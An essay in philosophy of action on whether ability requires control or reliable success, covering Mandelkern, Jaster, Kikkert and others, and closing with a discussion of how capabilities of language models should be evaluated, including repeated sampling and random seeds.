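Suppose Susie has a 0.1% chance of hitting a bullseye if she throws, but only a 50% chance of throwing at all. The chance that she will hit a bullseye is then 0.05%, but the chance that she can hit one still seems to be 0.1%. Or suppose a basketball coach is choosing one of five players to take a free throw and asks her assistant how likely it is that Ginger can make it. If Ginger has a 10% chance of making the shot when picked, the right answer is 10%, even though she has only a 20% chance of being picked and so a 2% chance that she will make a free throw.

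Claims about the past are harder to test because "was able to" often means "did". Mandelkern first makes it clear that Ginger never took the shot, then asks for the chance that she was even able to make one. He still gets 10%, though he admits the judgement is shaky. He also uses languages in which the form of the verb separates the two meanings. A Hindi speaker gave 10% for the claim that Ginger was able to make a free throw and 2% for the claim that she made one, and French speakers gave matching answers.

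That is enough to show that people aren't simply reporting how likely she is to do it. It is weak evidence for anything more precise, because it rests on Mandelkern's own judgements, what he calls "informal polling", and a few informants.

### Kenny's cards again

Kenny held that someone who draws a card unseen can't draw a red one and can't draw a black one. Mandelkern agrees that if Alice is drawing a card unseen, we shouldn't *say* that she can draw a red one, but it doesn't follow that she can't. There is a 50% chance that she can, which is too low for us to assert it. If her lack of control were the reason we shouldn't say it, we would be certain that she can't. Likewise, there is at least a 50% chance that Kenny can spell "seize" on any occasion when he guesses. In another sense, Alice certainly can draw a red card, because she can reach for one, but Kenny needs a sense in which she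 certainly can't.

This explains what is wrong with each half of "Alice can draw a red card or she can draw a black card", but not what is wrong with the whole. On Mandelkern's view, each half has a 50% chance of being true and they can't both be true, so the whole is certain and can't sound bad because of a low probability. Boylan's dartboard raises the same problem on a larger scale. "I will hit region 1 or region 2 or …" is obviously true, but replacing "will" with "can" turns it into a boast.

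Santorio has a simpler example. A glance into a crystal ball shows us that Ben, a mediocre player, is about to hit the target by luck. We still wouldn't say that Ben is able to hit the target on this throw. But if we trust the ball, then by the success principle we should be certain that he is. Mandelkern grants that before asserting that someone is able to do something, we may often need to know that she has control over it. That would cover both cases, but somebody who denies that ability involves control then has to explain why we need to know about control before we may speak of ability. (The wording may matter too. "Ben will be able to hit it this time" sounds better than "Ben is able to hit it", perhaps because the second suggests a standing skill.)

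### An equation for ability

In all of Mandelkern's examples so far, the chance that someone is able to do a thing equals the chance that she does it, given that she tries:

$$\Pr(\text{S is able to do } A) = \Pr(\text{S does } A \mid \text{S tries to do } A)$$

He calls this the Agentive Thesis. It follows from the simple conditional account together with a popular view about conditionals. The chance that a coin will land heads if someone flips it is 50%, which is also the chance of heads given a flip. If "Susie can hit the bullseye" means "if Susie tries to hit the bullseye, she will", then its chance should be the chance of a hit given a try. (On some theories, "if someone flips the coin, it will land heads" is true only if the flip makes heads inevitable. Those theories give it no chance of being true, and Mandelkern rejects them partly for that reason.)

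The equation even fits some things that can't try. If a lift loaded with 3,000 pounds has a 30% chance of snapping its cable and a 70% chance of working, then there is a 70% chance that it is able to carry 3,000 pounds. Mandelkern attributes the trying in this case to anyone who might load the lift.

For Susie's next throw, the various views give these answers:

| View | Chance that Susie can hit the bullseye |
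|---|---|
| Possibility account | 100% |
| Ability requires control, or frequent enough success | 0% |
| Ability claims presuppose control | no sensible answer, or 0% |
| Simple conditional account | 0.1% |

The possibility account implies the success principle, but it would make us too confident in Susie's ability. We are sure that a hit is compatible with her physique and surroundings, so on that account we should be sure that she can hit the bullseye.

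A defender of the possibility account could try holding more facts fixed. If the relevant worlds match ours in everything that will decide this throw, down to the twitch of her wrist, then Susie hits the bullseye in all of them or in none. We don't know which, so the chance that she can hit it is 0.1% after all. But she may not throw, and then the relevant worlds have to be ones where she does throw and everything else stays as close as possible to how things are. That is the usual way of spelling out "if she threw, she would hit it". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conditional account is arguably one version of the possibility account, and here the possibility account becomes the conditional one. So the argument doesn't rule out every possibility account, but it does count against any version on which a single hit among a thousand ways the throw might go is enough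 to show, in advance, that she can hit the bullseye.

Mandelkern acknowledges that the equation has exceptions. In the lift with the crossed wires, the chance that Susie reaches the second floor given that she tries to is zero, but the chance that she can get there is much higher. For the man who breathes abnormally whenever he tries to breathe normally, the chance that he breathes normally given that he tries to is low, but the chance that he can is close to 100%. Mandelkern therefore treats the equation as a default. The act conditional analysis agrees with it in most ordinary cases and differs from it in these two.

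These exceptions help him in one respect, by showing that people don't always replace the question "Is she able to?" with "Would she succeed if she tried?", a subtler mistake than confusing "able" with "will". If they always did, they would say that there is no chance that Susie can reach the second floor, and they don't.

Another case is less comfortable for him. Ann has two shuffled packs and may draw one card from either. What is the chance that she can draw a club? A quarter, most people would say, and the equation agrees. But if drawing from the first pack and drawing from the second count as two available actions, the act conditional analysis gives the chance that at least one of them would produce a club:

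$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 - \tfrac1{16} = \tfrac7{16}$$

Nobody seems to understand the question that way. Mandelkern suspects that the problem is how people judge the probability of complicated conditionals.

### Ways of resisting

Mandelkern has two answers to the objection that people are bad at probability, so their judgements about Susie may not be trustworthy. First, he doesn't need the exact figure, because the judgement that she *might* be able to hit the bullseye is enough to refute the control condition. Second, people who commit a well-known fallacy, such as ignoring how common a disease is when they interpret a test result, can usually see their mistake once someone explains it, but he knows of no explanation that would persuade anyone to lower their estimate from 0.1% to zero. This seems right, though it shows only that the judgement is stable.

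A more promising reply is that "able" has two senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability. Anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in the simple sense, but intentional ability requires some control over the result. Perhaps Mandelkern's questions bring out the simple sense, while Kenny was interested in intentional ability. Mandelkern replies that if "able" had a sense that required control, we should be able to hear it in "There is no chance that Susie will be able to hit a bullseye, but she might hit one", but he hears only a contradiction.

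Schwarz's example of a locked safe challenges that reply. Maisy doesn't know the combination and has time for only a few attempts. Someone asks whether anyone is able to open the safe, and she answers, "Sorry, I'm not." Her answer seems true, even though she might dial the right numbers by luck. Schwarz concludes that "able" has a strong sense, in which Maisy isn't able to open the safe, and a weak sense, in which she is, because dialling those numbers is within her power.

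But Maisy's chance is tiny, and people often deny what is very unlikely, as when someone with a lottery ticket says that she won't win. To separate luck from low odds, suppose that Maisy has narrowed the combination down to two and has time to try one. She still doesn't know which is right, so in the strong sense she isn't able to open the safe. Yet "Sorry, I'm not" would now be a strange answer, and "I might be" would be much better. This favours Mandelkern's view, at least for questions about what someone can do here and now.

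The last reply he considers is that how people talk about ability is irrelevant to what ability is. He finds it hard to see how this could be right, because if "Susie is able to hit the bullseye" can be true when she lacks control, then she can be able to hit it without control. Kenny's argument also appeals to what we would say, so his defenders can't dismiss this kind of evidence only when it goes against them. They could still introduce a stricter notion of ability for some purpose, such as deciding whom to rely on, but they would have to defend it as more useful, without appealing to the ordinary meaning of "able".

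### One throw and a standing skill

Mandelkern's argument concerns only specific abilities, such as Susie's ability to hit the bullseye at 3 pm. He thinks everyone will agree that the success principle is false of general abilities, which "very plausibly involve control". We also judge chances differently for general abilities. If we know that Susie hits one bullseye in a thousand throws, we say that she isn't generally able to hit bullseyes, not that there is a 0.1% chance that she is.

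Even several successes in a row may not be enough to show a general ability. *Causal dependence in ability and actuality* (Nadathur, 2020) begins with a man called Brown, who hit three bull's-eyes in a row at a shooting gallery. He had fired 600 rounds before that without coming close, and his later shots were just as wild. Brown was able to hit three in a row on that occasion, but that doesn't show he is any good at target practice.

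## How often must attempts succeed for there to be an ability?

Brown hit three bull's-eyes in a row but wasn't a good shot. The obvious explanation is that three hits in more than 600 rounds are too few. The reliability condition is the general thesis that one has an ability only if one's attempts succeed often enough. In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) defends a detailed version, which she calls the success view.

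### Counting possible attempts

To find out whether an agent has the ability to do A, the success view takes all the relevant possible situations where she means to do A and asks in what proportion of them she does it. She has the ability if and only if that proportion is high enough. Jaster calls it the modal success rate:

$$\text{modal success rate} = \frac{\text{relevant situations in which S intends to do } A \text{ and does it}}{\text{relevant situations in which S intends to do } A}$$

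A situation is a stretch of a possible world. Whole worlds would be too coarse, since someone may intend the same thing many times in one world. The attempts in the formula are possible attempts. An agent's track record, the share of her actual attempts that succeeded, is only evidence about them, so someone who has never been near a match may still be able to light one.

The view combines parts of both older accounts. Context selects a range of relevant situations, as in the possibility account, though one success among them is rarely enough for ability. The only situations that count are those in which the agent means to do the thing, as in the conditional account, but they include more than the closest one.

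It can also give Kenny's verdict on the cards if the threshold is above a half. When he intends to pick a red card, he succeeds in half of the relevant situations, and the same goes for black. When he intends to pick a card that is red or black, he always succeeds. So he can pick a card that is red or black, but can't pick a red one and can't pick a black one. If the threshold is a half or lower, he can do all three.

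The conditional account wrongly implies that Betty, who is in a coma, can raise her arm, because if she intended to raise it, she would be awake and would raise it. Jaster holds the coma fixed, so there are no relevant situations in which Betty intends to raise her arm. The proportion of successes is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so it can't be high enough for her to have the ability.

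General and specific abilities also differ in which facts we hold fixed. Suppose Fred has often done handstands, but his arm is now broken. To judge what he can do in general, we hold fixed his muscles and sense of balance but let the state of his arm vary, and he usually succeeds. To judge what he can do now, we also hold the broken arm fixed, and he doesn't. Other philosophers have said that a general ability depends only on the agent's internal features. Jaster disagrees, because the ability to impress John depends a great deal on John. She thinks we hold fixed the agent's *stable* features, most of which happen to be internal.

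If we hold every fact fixed, only the actual situation is left, so the success rate is either 1 or 0. Jaster imagines jumping a fence by "a marvelous stroke of sheer luck", a jump she will never manage again, and says she was obviously able to jump it at that moment. She calls this narrowest kind of ability a particular ability. For it, she accepts the success principle and also the harsher rule that anyone who intends to do something and fails wasn't able to do it. But she thinks people usually ignore the agent's motives when they talk about ability and hold only the rest of the situation fixed, which is why we say that a vegetarian could have eaten the meat.

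Abilities come in degrees, and so do success rates. An archer who hits the target in more of the relevant situations is the more reliable archer. But two pianists may both get through a piece every time, one beautifully and the other badly, so Jaster adds a second measure for achievement. Each performance gets a value between 0 (too poor to count as a performance at all) and 1 (ideal). She then sketches a way to combine the two measures:

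$$SR = (m \times R) + (n \times A)$$

$R$ is the agent's reliability and $A$ is her achievement. The context determines the weights $m$ and $n$, and whether $A$ is the value of her average, best or worst performance. We may judge an emergency doctor by her worst results. A hedge fund manager who occasionally wins a fortune but otherwise loses huge amounts usually counts as worse than a cautious one, so in that case the average matters. The context also determines how high the total must be before we say without qualification that someone can do the thing.

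### A good chance of success

Willer similarly suggests in passing, in *Two Puzzles about Ability Can*, that ordinary speakers tend to think of people as skilled at something if they believe those people have "a good chance at succeeding" if they try. Mandelkern reads both this and Jaster's view as proposals that ability requires success above some threshold.

Willer's theory is slightly different. He holds that someone can do a thing only if an action that ensures it is available to her, and that an action is available only if she understands well enough how to bring the result about. Her chance of success affects whether we credit her with that understanding. Willer says he can easily pick a raffle ticket but can't just pick a winning one, and if his ticket wins, we attribute it to luck.

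Mandelkern's argument from Susie's 0.1% chance of being able to hit the bullseye at 3 pm counts against any threshold, however low. The problem also arises for people above the threshold, because a threshold turns every known success rate into a certainty that the person can succeed or a certainty that they can't. Everyone knows that Ginger makes 10% of her free throws. If the threshold is 15%, it is certain that she can't make this one, and if it is 5%, it is certain that she can. Neither threshold gives Mandelkern's answer, which is that the probability that she can make it is 10%.

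Defenders of the success view can reply. A question about 3 pm concerns a specific ability, so we might hold every fact fixed. Jaster assumes that the facts determine the outcome for these narrowest abilities, so Susie's rate is then either 1 or 0. We don't know which, but there is a 0.1% chance that it is 1. If there is only a 50% chance that Susie will try to hit the bullseye, the chance that she has the particular ability falls to 0.05%, because she lacks it if she doesn't intend to hit the bullseye. Mandelkern's answer in that case is still 0.1%. The success view also gives 0.1% if we let Susie's motives vary and hold everything else fixed.

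This is a good reply, but it makes the choice of threshold irrelevant. When the success rate can only be 1 or 0, thresholds of 1% and 99% give the same verdicts. So the reliability condition can be useful only for general abilities, and Mandelkern does not object to it there.

### Thirty per cent and fifty per cent

No single success rate can be the threshold for every ability. A baseball batter who hits safely in 30% of his turns at bat can hit, but Kenny, who guesses at the spelling of "seize" and gets it right 50% of the time, can't spell it. (Both are claims about general abilities, so Mandelkern's point about Kenny's chances on a particular occasion doesn't affect them.) A single threshold would have to be no higher than 30% to count the batter as able and at the same time higher than 50% to exclude Kenny.

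In other cases, success rates match ability even less well. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, say that Usain Bolt has the ability to match his best time for the 100 metres, although he almost always fails when he tries. Kikkert (2022), in *Ability’s Two Dimensions of Robustness*, says that she can never exercise an ability to roll a number lower than six with a fair die, although her odds of rolling one are very good.

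| Task | Success rate | Does the person have the general ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Bolt runs 100 metres in 9.58 seconds | very low | yes |
| The batter hits safely | 30% | yes |
| Kenny spells "seize" | 50% | no |
| Someone rolls a number lower than six | 83% | no |
| A good golfer holes an easy putt | 99% | yes |

Jaster holds that the required success rate varies with the context, so the table doesn't refute her view. But unless we can say what in the context changes that rate, her view is compatible with any verdicts about who has an ability.

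Her measure of achievement doesn't help with Bolt, even though his best runs are very good. Failures count as 0 and no performance counts as more than 1, so his average can't be higher than his success rate. Judging him by his best performance would give him the ability, but the same test would imply that Kenny's hopeless darts player can hit the bull, because a bullseye is as good as a throw at the bull can be.

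Perhaps we demand less of people when the task is difficult. Batting is difficult because the pitcher is trying to get the batter out, while most educated adults can spell a five-letter word. That would also explain the cases of Bolt and the man with the wheelbarrow above Niagara Falls. But hitting the bull is difficult for a small child, and we don't lower the standard so far that Susie's one in a thousand is enough. If "difficult" just means that very few attempts succeed, winning a lottery is even more difficult, and nobody thinks a winner has an ability to win lotteries.

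A more promising idea is to compare the success rate, $p$, with the rate to expect from guessing, $g$. A standard correction is

$$\frac{p-g}{1-g},$$

which is 0 for someone who does no better than a guesser and 1 for someone who never fails. Kenny scores 0, and so does the person with the die. If somebody who swung the bat at random would hit safely 1% of the time, the batter scores about 0.29. Nobody runs 100 metres in 9.58 seconds by guessing, so Bolt's score is low but positive. This sorts the whole table correctly.

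But it isn't obvious what counts as guessing. Someone who typed five letters at random would produce "seize" once in 11,881,376 attempts, and by that standard Kenny does almost six million times better than chance. He scores 0 only if the guesser knows everything about the word that Kenny knows. A score above 0 also can't be enough for an ability. If it were, a darts player who hit the bull three times in a thousand throws, when others hit it once in a thousand, would be able to hit it.

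A success rate may also exceed chance for the wrong reason. In *Ability vs. control*, Mandelkern (2024) quotes Santorio's example of Ben, a mediocre darts player whose friend is a magician. As soon as the dart leaves Ben's hand, she will cast a spell that steers it to the target. Ben can't miss, yet on one reading "Ben is able to hit the target on this throw" sounds false. Jaster could say that Ben lacks the general ability but has the specific one, because the magician is part of his situation. But the sentence is about this throw, so on that account it should sound true.

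The speaker's purpose clearly makes some difference. A person who lands a plane safely in 30% of attempts can't land a plane, and the obvious contrast with the batter is that a team can tolerate his failures. But suppose Kenny's quiz team has to spell "seize", there is no penalty for a wrong answer, and none of his teammates knows how to begin. They should let Kenny answer, since he has a 50% chance of being right. They still wouldn't say that he can spell the word, only that he might get it right. Our purposes may settle how reliable people have to be, but Kenny seems to lack something that no change of purpose would supply.

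### Control here, availability elsewhere

Schwarz's *Ability, control, and chance*, a follow-up to *Ability and Possibility*, separates two intuitions about what ability requires. One is that an able person succeeds reliably in a variety of circumstances. The other is that she can guarantee success without relying on favourable circumstances. Kikkert builds a theory around a similar distinction.

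She begins with acts that are accessible to an agent, which are at least the acts that the agent ends up performing or could choose to perform. An agent has local control if she can perform the act in such a way that she would also succeed in all the very nearest scenarios, where things go slightly differently. An act is globally available if it is accessible to her across many different circumstances. The two can come apart, as they do here for the learner driver and for the roll of a number lower than six:

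| | Accessible in few circumstances | Accessible in many circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| **Without local control** | rolling a six | rolling a number lower than six |
| **With local control** | a learner driver parks in an easy spot | an experienced driver parks |

When the learner parks, she would still have managed it if the kerb had been a little closer, but she may be unable to park on a hill or in the dark. The die lands below six five times out of six wherever we roll it, but each time a slightly different flick of the wrist could have produced a six.

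Reliable success in some situations and lucky success in all of them can produce the same overall success rate. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of street. One driver can always park on three of them and never on the other seven. Another parks by luck, three times in ten, on every kind. Both drivers have a success rate of 30%, but only the first has any control over the outcome.

Why require success in *all* the nearest scenarios, and not just in most of them? Kikkert's argument concerns a translator. Suppose that the translator gets each sentence right in 99% of nearby scenarios, and that her mistakes are independent of one another. For a text of 300 sentences, the chance of getting every sentence right is

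$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

If success in most nearby scenarios were enough, a translator could exercise her ability to translate each sentence of a text, yet her success with the whole text could be too lucky to count as exercising an ability to translate it. Kikkert finds this implausible. Requiring success in all the nearest scenarios avoids this result, because a translator who succeeds with each sentence in all of them also succeeds with the whole text in all of them.

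The argument is open to doubt. A basketball player who makes 90% of her free throws has about a one in 200 chance of making 50 in a row. If she does, it seems natural to credit each shot to her skill but call the streak lucky. Kikkert would have to say either that the streak was also an exercise of ability or that some of the shots weren't.

Local control suggests a better account of the batter and the speller. Sometimes the batter times his swing well enough that he would still have hit safely if the pitch had come in slightly lower. Kenny never has this kind of control when he spells "seize", because whenever he writes "ei" he could just as easily have written "ie". So many of the batter's successes may be controlled and none of Kenny's are, even though Kenny succeeds 50% of the time and the batter only 30%.

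We still have to say how near a failure must be before it counts against an agent, even if we no longer have to say how often she must succeed. A batter's margin is small, and a large enough change in the pitch would have made him miss every time. Kikkert accepts that control comes in degrees and that an agent has more of it the further away the nearest failure is.

Kikkert also discusses a case in which ability seems not to require success in nearby scenarios. Artemis shoots at a practice target and hits it, unaware that her brother Apollo has put a spell on all the other targets, so that a force field stops any arrow that comes near them. She could easily have aimed at one of those and failed, yet her hit seems to be the work of a very good archer. Kikkert replies that the nearest scenarios are those at least as normal for the task as the actual one. On this view, Artemis exercised her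 ability to hit targets, since she would have hit other normal targets too, but not an ability to hit targets in bewitched surroundings. Others conclude that what matters is why the arrow hit, not whether the success was robust.

### Surprises and flukes

Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard as he writes, to make ten legible carbon copies. The man has no confidence that he is succeeding, but Davidson thought that if he is, he is making the copies intentionally. The case became the most famous objection to Elizabeth Anscombe's view that people who act intentionally know what they are doing.

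Michael Thompson and Will Small defend a view like Anscombe's by distinguishing two versions of the story. In the first, the man can check the bottom sheet and, if necessary, write again on whatever is left of the stack, so he knows that he is making ten copies even if his first attempt doesn't go all the way through. In the second, he has only one try and doesn't know that he is making ten copies, but they say that his success would be luck, and Thompson compares him to someone who wins the lottery.

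Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, thinks this confuses surprising successes with fluky ones. Suppose you name a number from one to six, roll a die, and win unless your number comes up. You have a five-in-six chance of winning, so a win is no surprise, but it is still sheer luck. Now suppose a dancer has mastered a difficult move in practice but is so nervous at the recital that she expects to get it wrong. If she gets it right, she may well be surprised, but her success isn't a fluke.

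For Kirley, a success is a fluke when it doesn't manifest the agent's knowledge of how to achieve it. His test is whether it makes sense to ask how intelligently the agent chose and carried out her method. The man with the carbon paper passes because pressing hard is a sensible way to mark ten sheets, and he does it as competently as he would for two or five. The lottery winner fails because no choice of ticket is smarter than any other. The man's doubt about whether he knows how to make the copies doesn't matter. A pianist who hasn't practised for years may also wonder whether she still knows how to play the *Moonlight Sonata*, and find out by playing it.

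Kirley's chess player, Peter, is in much the same position as Kenny. Peter knows that exactly one of two procedures will force checkmate, but he can't remember which, and he has no time to work it out. He picks one arbitrarily and wins. He knew far more than a beginner would, but there was nothing smart about his choice. Likewise, Kenny knows nearly all of the spelling of "seize" and guesses the rest. His guessing explains why he can't spell the word, and this explanation doesn't refer to how often he is right.

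The batter is a harder case than he first seemed. Kirley points out in a footnote that in many sports the right move depends on what an opponent is about to do, which the player usually can't know. He thinks some successes of this kind fall short of intentional action. A batter who has to decide early whether a fast pitch is coming is partly in Peter's position, but he also has to time and aim his swing, which he can do well or badly.

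The carbon copier isn't a clear example of a rare success that is more than a fluke. A success can surprise the agent without being rare, because surprise depends on how likely she thinks she is to succeed, not on how often she would. The copier lacks confidence, but nothing Davidson says rules out that he would make ten legible copies 95 times in 100. Kirley says that the copier's success would attest to "an ability he could exercise again in relevantly similar circumstances". Kirley also allows that the performance might lack intelligence if the man did something he can't do reliably, such as pressing with the greatest force his muscles can produce. The die game is still a good example of a frequent success that is a fluke.

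### Can a rare success manifest an ability?

Ernest Sosa and John Greco hold that someone knows a thing when she believes the truth because of her own cognitive abilities. Sosa calls a performance "apt" if it is "accurate because adroit" (Kearl 2023, *What we know when we act*). Kearl describes a man called Al who enters a darts competition in a bar, having never played before. He copies what he takes to be the movements of a darts player, hits the bullseye with his first throw, and misses with every throw after that. Al's first throw was accurate, but not because it was adroit, so it was not apt by Sosa's standard. Ben's throw was not apt either, because it was accurate only thanks to the magician.

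This account still depends on success rates, despite its use of the word "because". Vetter and Jaster quote Sosa's definition of a competence as a disposition that would, in suitably normal conditions, "ensure (or make highly likely)" success. They also quote Greco, for whom someone with an ability has "a high rate of success" across the relevant close worlds. On these definitions, a success manifests an ability only if a reliable disposition produced it, so they keep the reliability condition and add another about what explains the success.

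Bolt's record is probably the best case for rare abilities. He almost never runs that fast, but his speed, training and technique explain the record, so we can't put it down to luck as we can Al's bullseye. Vetter and Jaster also mention artists who produce something truly innovative only once or twice in their lives. Trying hard may even hinder them, and the idea may come over lunch or in the shower after years of fruitless work. Vetter and Jaster conclude that an ability can require much less reliability than the corresponding disposition, and in some cases none.

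Alan Millar and Carter disagree about what it takes to exercise an ability. Millar holds that "there is no gap between manifestation and success", so that someone exercises an ability to do A only when she does A. Carter's *Exercising Abilities* gives the example of a pole vaulter who has to demonstrate that he can clear ten feet. A rival has told him that the bar should be at thirteen, so he clears thirteen instead. It would be pointless for the coach to ask him to jump again at ten feet, because he has already exercised his ability to clear ten feet by clearing thirteen. If Carter is right that people can exercise an ability without doing what it is an ability to do, then a batter may exercise his ability to hit even when he swings and misses, and his successes could be rare even though he exercises the ability all the time.

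Someone who thinks that an ability must be reliable can say instead that Bolt could reliably run faster than almost anyone else, which accounts for most of his record, but that he also needed a good start and a good day for the last few hundredths of a second. Kirley's example of a strong applicant to a prestigious medical school is similar. Her merits help explain why she gets in, but she also needs some luck with the competition, so she doesn't get in intentionally.

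A deeper reason to keep some connection with success rates is that they help us tell a skilful movement from a lucky one. Al's bullseye can also be explained by what he did, since his arm moved in just the right way. To say that his skill doesn't explain it, we have to say something about what else would have happened when he threw like that, or tried to, and so about how often such attempts succeed. Someone who wants to do without rates altogether needs another way to make the distinction. Kirley's test of intelligence is one, but it works better for choosing a chess move than for the fine details of a throw.

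The two sides may be closer than they seem, because a success rate depends on which situations we count. Bolt's 9.58 seconds was exceptional among all his races, but he might have run it fairly often in situations that matched that race in his fitness, the track and the wind. Al's success would stay rare unless we matched the situations down to the exact movement of his arm, and by that standard everybody who succeeds has a perfect rate. On this compromise, a success can be rare overall and still manifest an ability, provided that it would be common in some less contrived set of situations.

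The compromise works less well for the artist. We would have to suppose there is some state of mind in which she would repeatedly produce great work, and Vetter and Jaster doubt that there always is one. The only evidence for such a state may be that she produced a great work once.

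## Does the reliability condition apply to language models?

A tester can rerun a language model from almost exactly the same state as many times as her budget allows, which nobody can do with an artist who produced one great work. The tester can therefore measure how often the model succeeds, but she still has to decide whether it must succeed often to have an ability. Harding and Sharadin (2024) answer that a model has a capability, roughly, when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

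### A program that ignores the question

Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM. Like a language model, it takes in some text and produces more text one token at a time. But it ignores the text it takes in, and every token in its vocabulary is equally likely to come next. Any answer a real model gives is therefore one that UNIFORM might give too. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the chance that it produces one particular 50-token answer is

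$$\left(\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{50} = (10^{-5})^{50} = 10^{-250}.$$

A model with a success probability of one in a thousand has a 50% chance of at least one success in 693 samples. UNIFORM would need about $7 \times 10^{249}$ samples to have the same chance.

But UNIFORM's chance of solving the problem isn't zero. If one success among the relevant possibilities is enough for ability, and every possible draw is relevant, then UNIFORM can solve it, along with every other problem whose solution fits within the length limit. Harding and Sharadin think UNIFORM has very few abilities. Schwarz, who defends a possibility account in *Ability, control, and chance*, could reply that it has all these abilities, but only in the weak sense of "able".

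UNIFORM is less informative about a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Any threshold above $10^{-250}$ would exclude UNIFORM in this example, and one in a thousand is $10^{247}$ times higher. UNIFORM's outputs also have nothing to do with the question. The same is true of a program that answers "yes" or "no" at random, and we wouldn't say that it can answer yes-or-no questions, even though it would be right about half the time. So UNIFORM may be a better argument for requiring that a success come about in the right way than for requiring a high success rate.

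### Kevin and the vases

Harding and Sharadin set three requirements for an account of what models can do. They illustrate these requirements with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

If Kevin is shown one forged vase and calls it a forgery, he may just have been lucky. The first requirement is therefore reliability. The more reliably he judges a range of vases, the stronger the evidence that he has the ability to spot forgeries. According to a footnote, the threshold depends on the capability, since a single success may be worrying if the capability is harmful.

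The second requirement is to distinguish competence from performance, as the linguist Noam Chomsky did in 1965. Kevin makes more mistakes when he is distracted or the room is dark, but he doesn't lose his ability. A language model's performance also depends heavily on conditions, including the wording of the prompt and even how the program splits text into tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions models that can't answer in the format a test requires but may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities they assign to the possible answers. So 999 failures don't prove that a model lacks an ability. Before discounting those failures, though, we would need some reason to think that the set-up was impairing the model's performance.

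The third requirement is non-coincidence. Kevin might judge every vase correctly because he has seen them all before and remembers their labels, or because he sorts them by condition and the forgeries happen to be the most damaged. Harding and Sharadin give a real example from BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others. Three rules of thumb largely explained its success. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which the rules gave the wrong answer, BERT did much worse.

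A high success rate can therefore be misleading. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues describe two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP consults a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION uses the formula $d = \tfrac12 g t^2$, which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. But if we ask about a time that isn't in the table, only EQUATION succeeds.

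### What it is for a model to try

According to Harding and Sharadin, people who work on machine learning generally assume that a model can do something if there is some set of background conditions in which it does it reliably. This is a possibility account that contains a reliability condition. It meets the first two requirements but not the third, so they add a conditional:

$$M \text{ can do } A \iff \begin{array}{l}\text{there are background conditions in which, reliably across questions,}\\ \text{if } M \text{ tries to do } A, \text{ then } M \text{ does } A\end{array}$$

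Here, a model tries to do A if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing A. This requires no will or intention, and the attempt may fail. For example, a model that doesn't carry a digit may still be trying to add.

We can test such an explanation by changing the input and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. If a model is adding, its answer should change when we change the numbers and stay the same when we change only the wording. Suppose a model answers 57 when we ask it for 23 + 34. Suppose it also answers 57 when we first tell it to output 57 whatever we ask, and when we first tell it to output a random number between 50 and 60 whatever we ask.

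| Instruction before the question | Change 23 to 24 | Change "+" to "plus" | Is the model trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | answer becomes 58 | answer stays 57 | yes |
| Output 57 | answer stays 57 | answer stays 57 | no |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | answer probably changes | answer probably changes | no |

In the second case, the answer doesn't respond to a change that matters, and in the third it responds to one that doesn't. (If all eleven numbers are equally likely, the third model has a one in 11 chance of repeating 57 after we change the wording. It would be wise to try several wordings.)

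Harding and Sharadin turn this into a procedure for evaluators:

1. Decide what counts as succeeding at A, and prepare many questions that call for it.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts and sampling settings.
3. Under each set, give the model every question and record an output.
4. Use a test chosen in advance to decide which outputs were attempts at A, and throw away the others.
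5. Conclude that the model can do A if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeded on the questions where it tried.

The fourth step matters most for models that refuse requests. Developers often train a model not to produce hate speech. Such a model rarely tries to, but it might well succeed if it did, so on this account it still has the ability. Harding and Sharadin advise caution if very few outputs pass this step, because the fifth step then relies on little evidence.

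### "But it just did it"

Harding and Sharadin agree that it seems strange to deny that a model can solve a problem when it has just solved it. They attribute this to a "circumstantial" reading of "can", on which the word means only that the circumstances allow something to happen. In that sense the model could obviously solve the problem, but so could UNIFORM. They accept that this reading is natural and may matter to people deciding where to use a model, but they deny that it is the one evaluators are interested in.

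This reply is compatible with much of Mandelkern's defence of the success principle, because that defence covers only specific abilities and Harding and Sharadin are concerned with general ones. All three could say that the model was able to solve the problem on that draw, but that this doesn't show a general ability.

The reply is less convincing when the claim is that the model can solve one particular problem. Someone who says this after one correct sample usually means more than that the circumstances allowed it once, because she expects the claim to hold for later samples of the same problem. She isn't claiming anything about other problems. To assess her claim, we need to know what reliability means for a single problem.

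### The same question a thousand times

Harding and Sharadin use "reliability" to mean success across different questions. Their procedure calls for only one output per question under each set of conditions, so two models can get the same score for different reasons. One may always solve the same 30 problems out of 100, while the other has a 30% chance of solving each. We could distinguish them only by running the problems again.

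In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish the strength of a disposition from its robustness. Strength is how likely the disposition is to show itself in the conditions that normally bring it out, and robustness is how wide a range of conditions will bring it out. If a dog sits almost every time its master tells it to, but never for anyone else, its disposition to sit is strong but not robust. The success probability $p$ on one question is a kind of strength, and success over many questions is a kind of robustness. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts at a problem therefore has at most a very weak disposition to solve it, however well it does on other problems.

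We could require both, but the definition itself has a problem. It requires the model to succeed only in *some* set of background conditions, and Harding and Sharadin include even the choice of random seed in these conditions.

### Can a lucky seed give a model an ability?

The seed determines every "random" choice, so if $p$ is one in a thousand, about one seed in a thousand leads to a correct sample. Once we find such a seed and keep it fixed, the model solves the problem every time. If the ability in question is solving this one problem, the model only has to be reliable on this problem, and now it is. So the definition seems to imply that the model can solve the problem after all, along with any other problem that has a lucky seed.

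For broader abilities, the same seed has to work for many questions. Suppose that the program accepts $2^{64}$ seeds, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, and that the model's chance on each of several problems is one in a thousand. If the results are independent, we should expect about 18 seeds that solve any six of these problems:

$$2^{64} \times (0.001)^6 \approx 18$$

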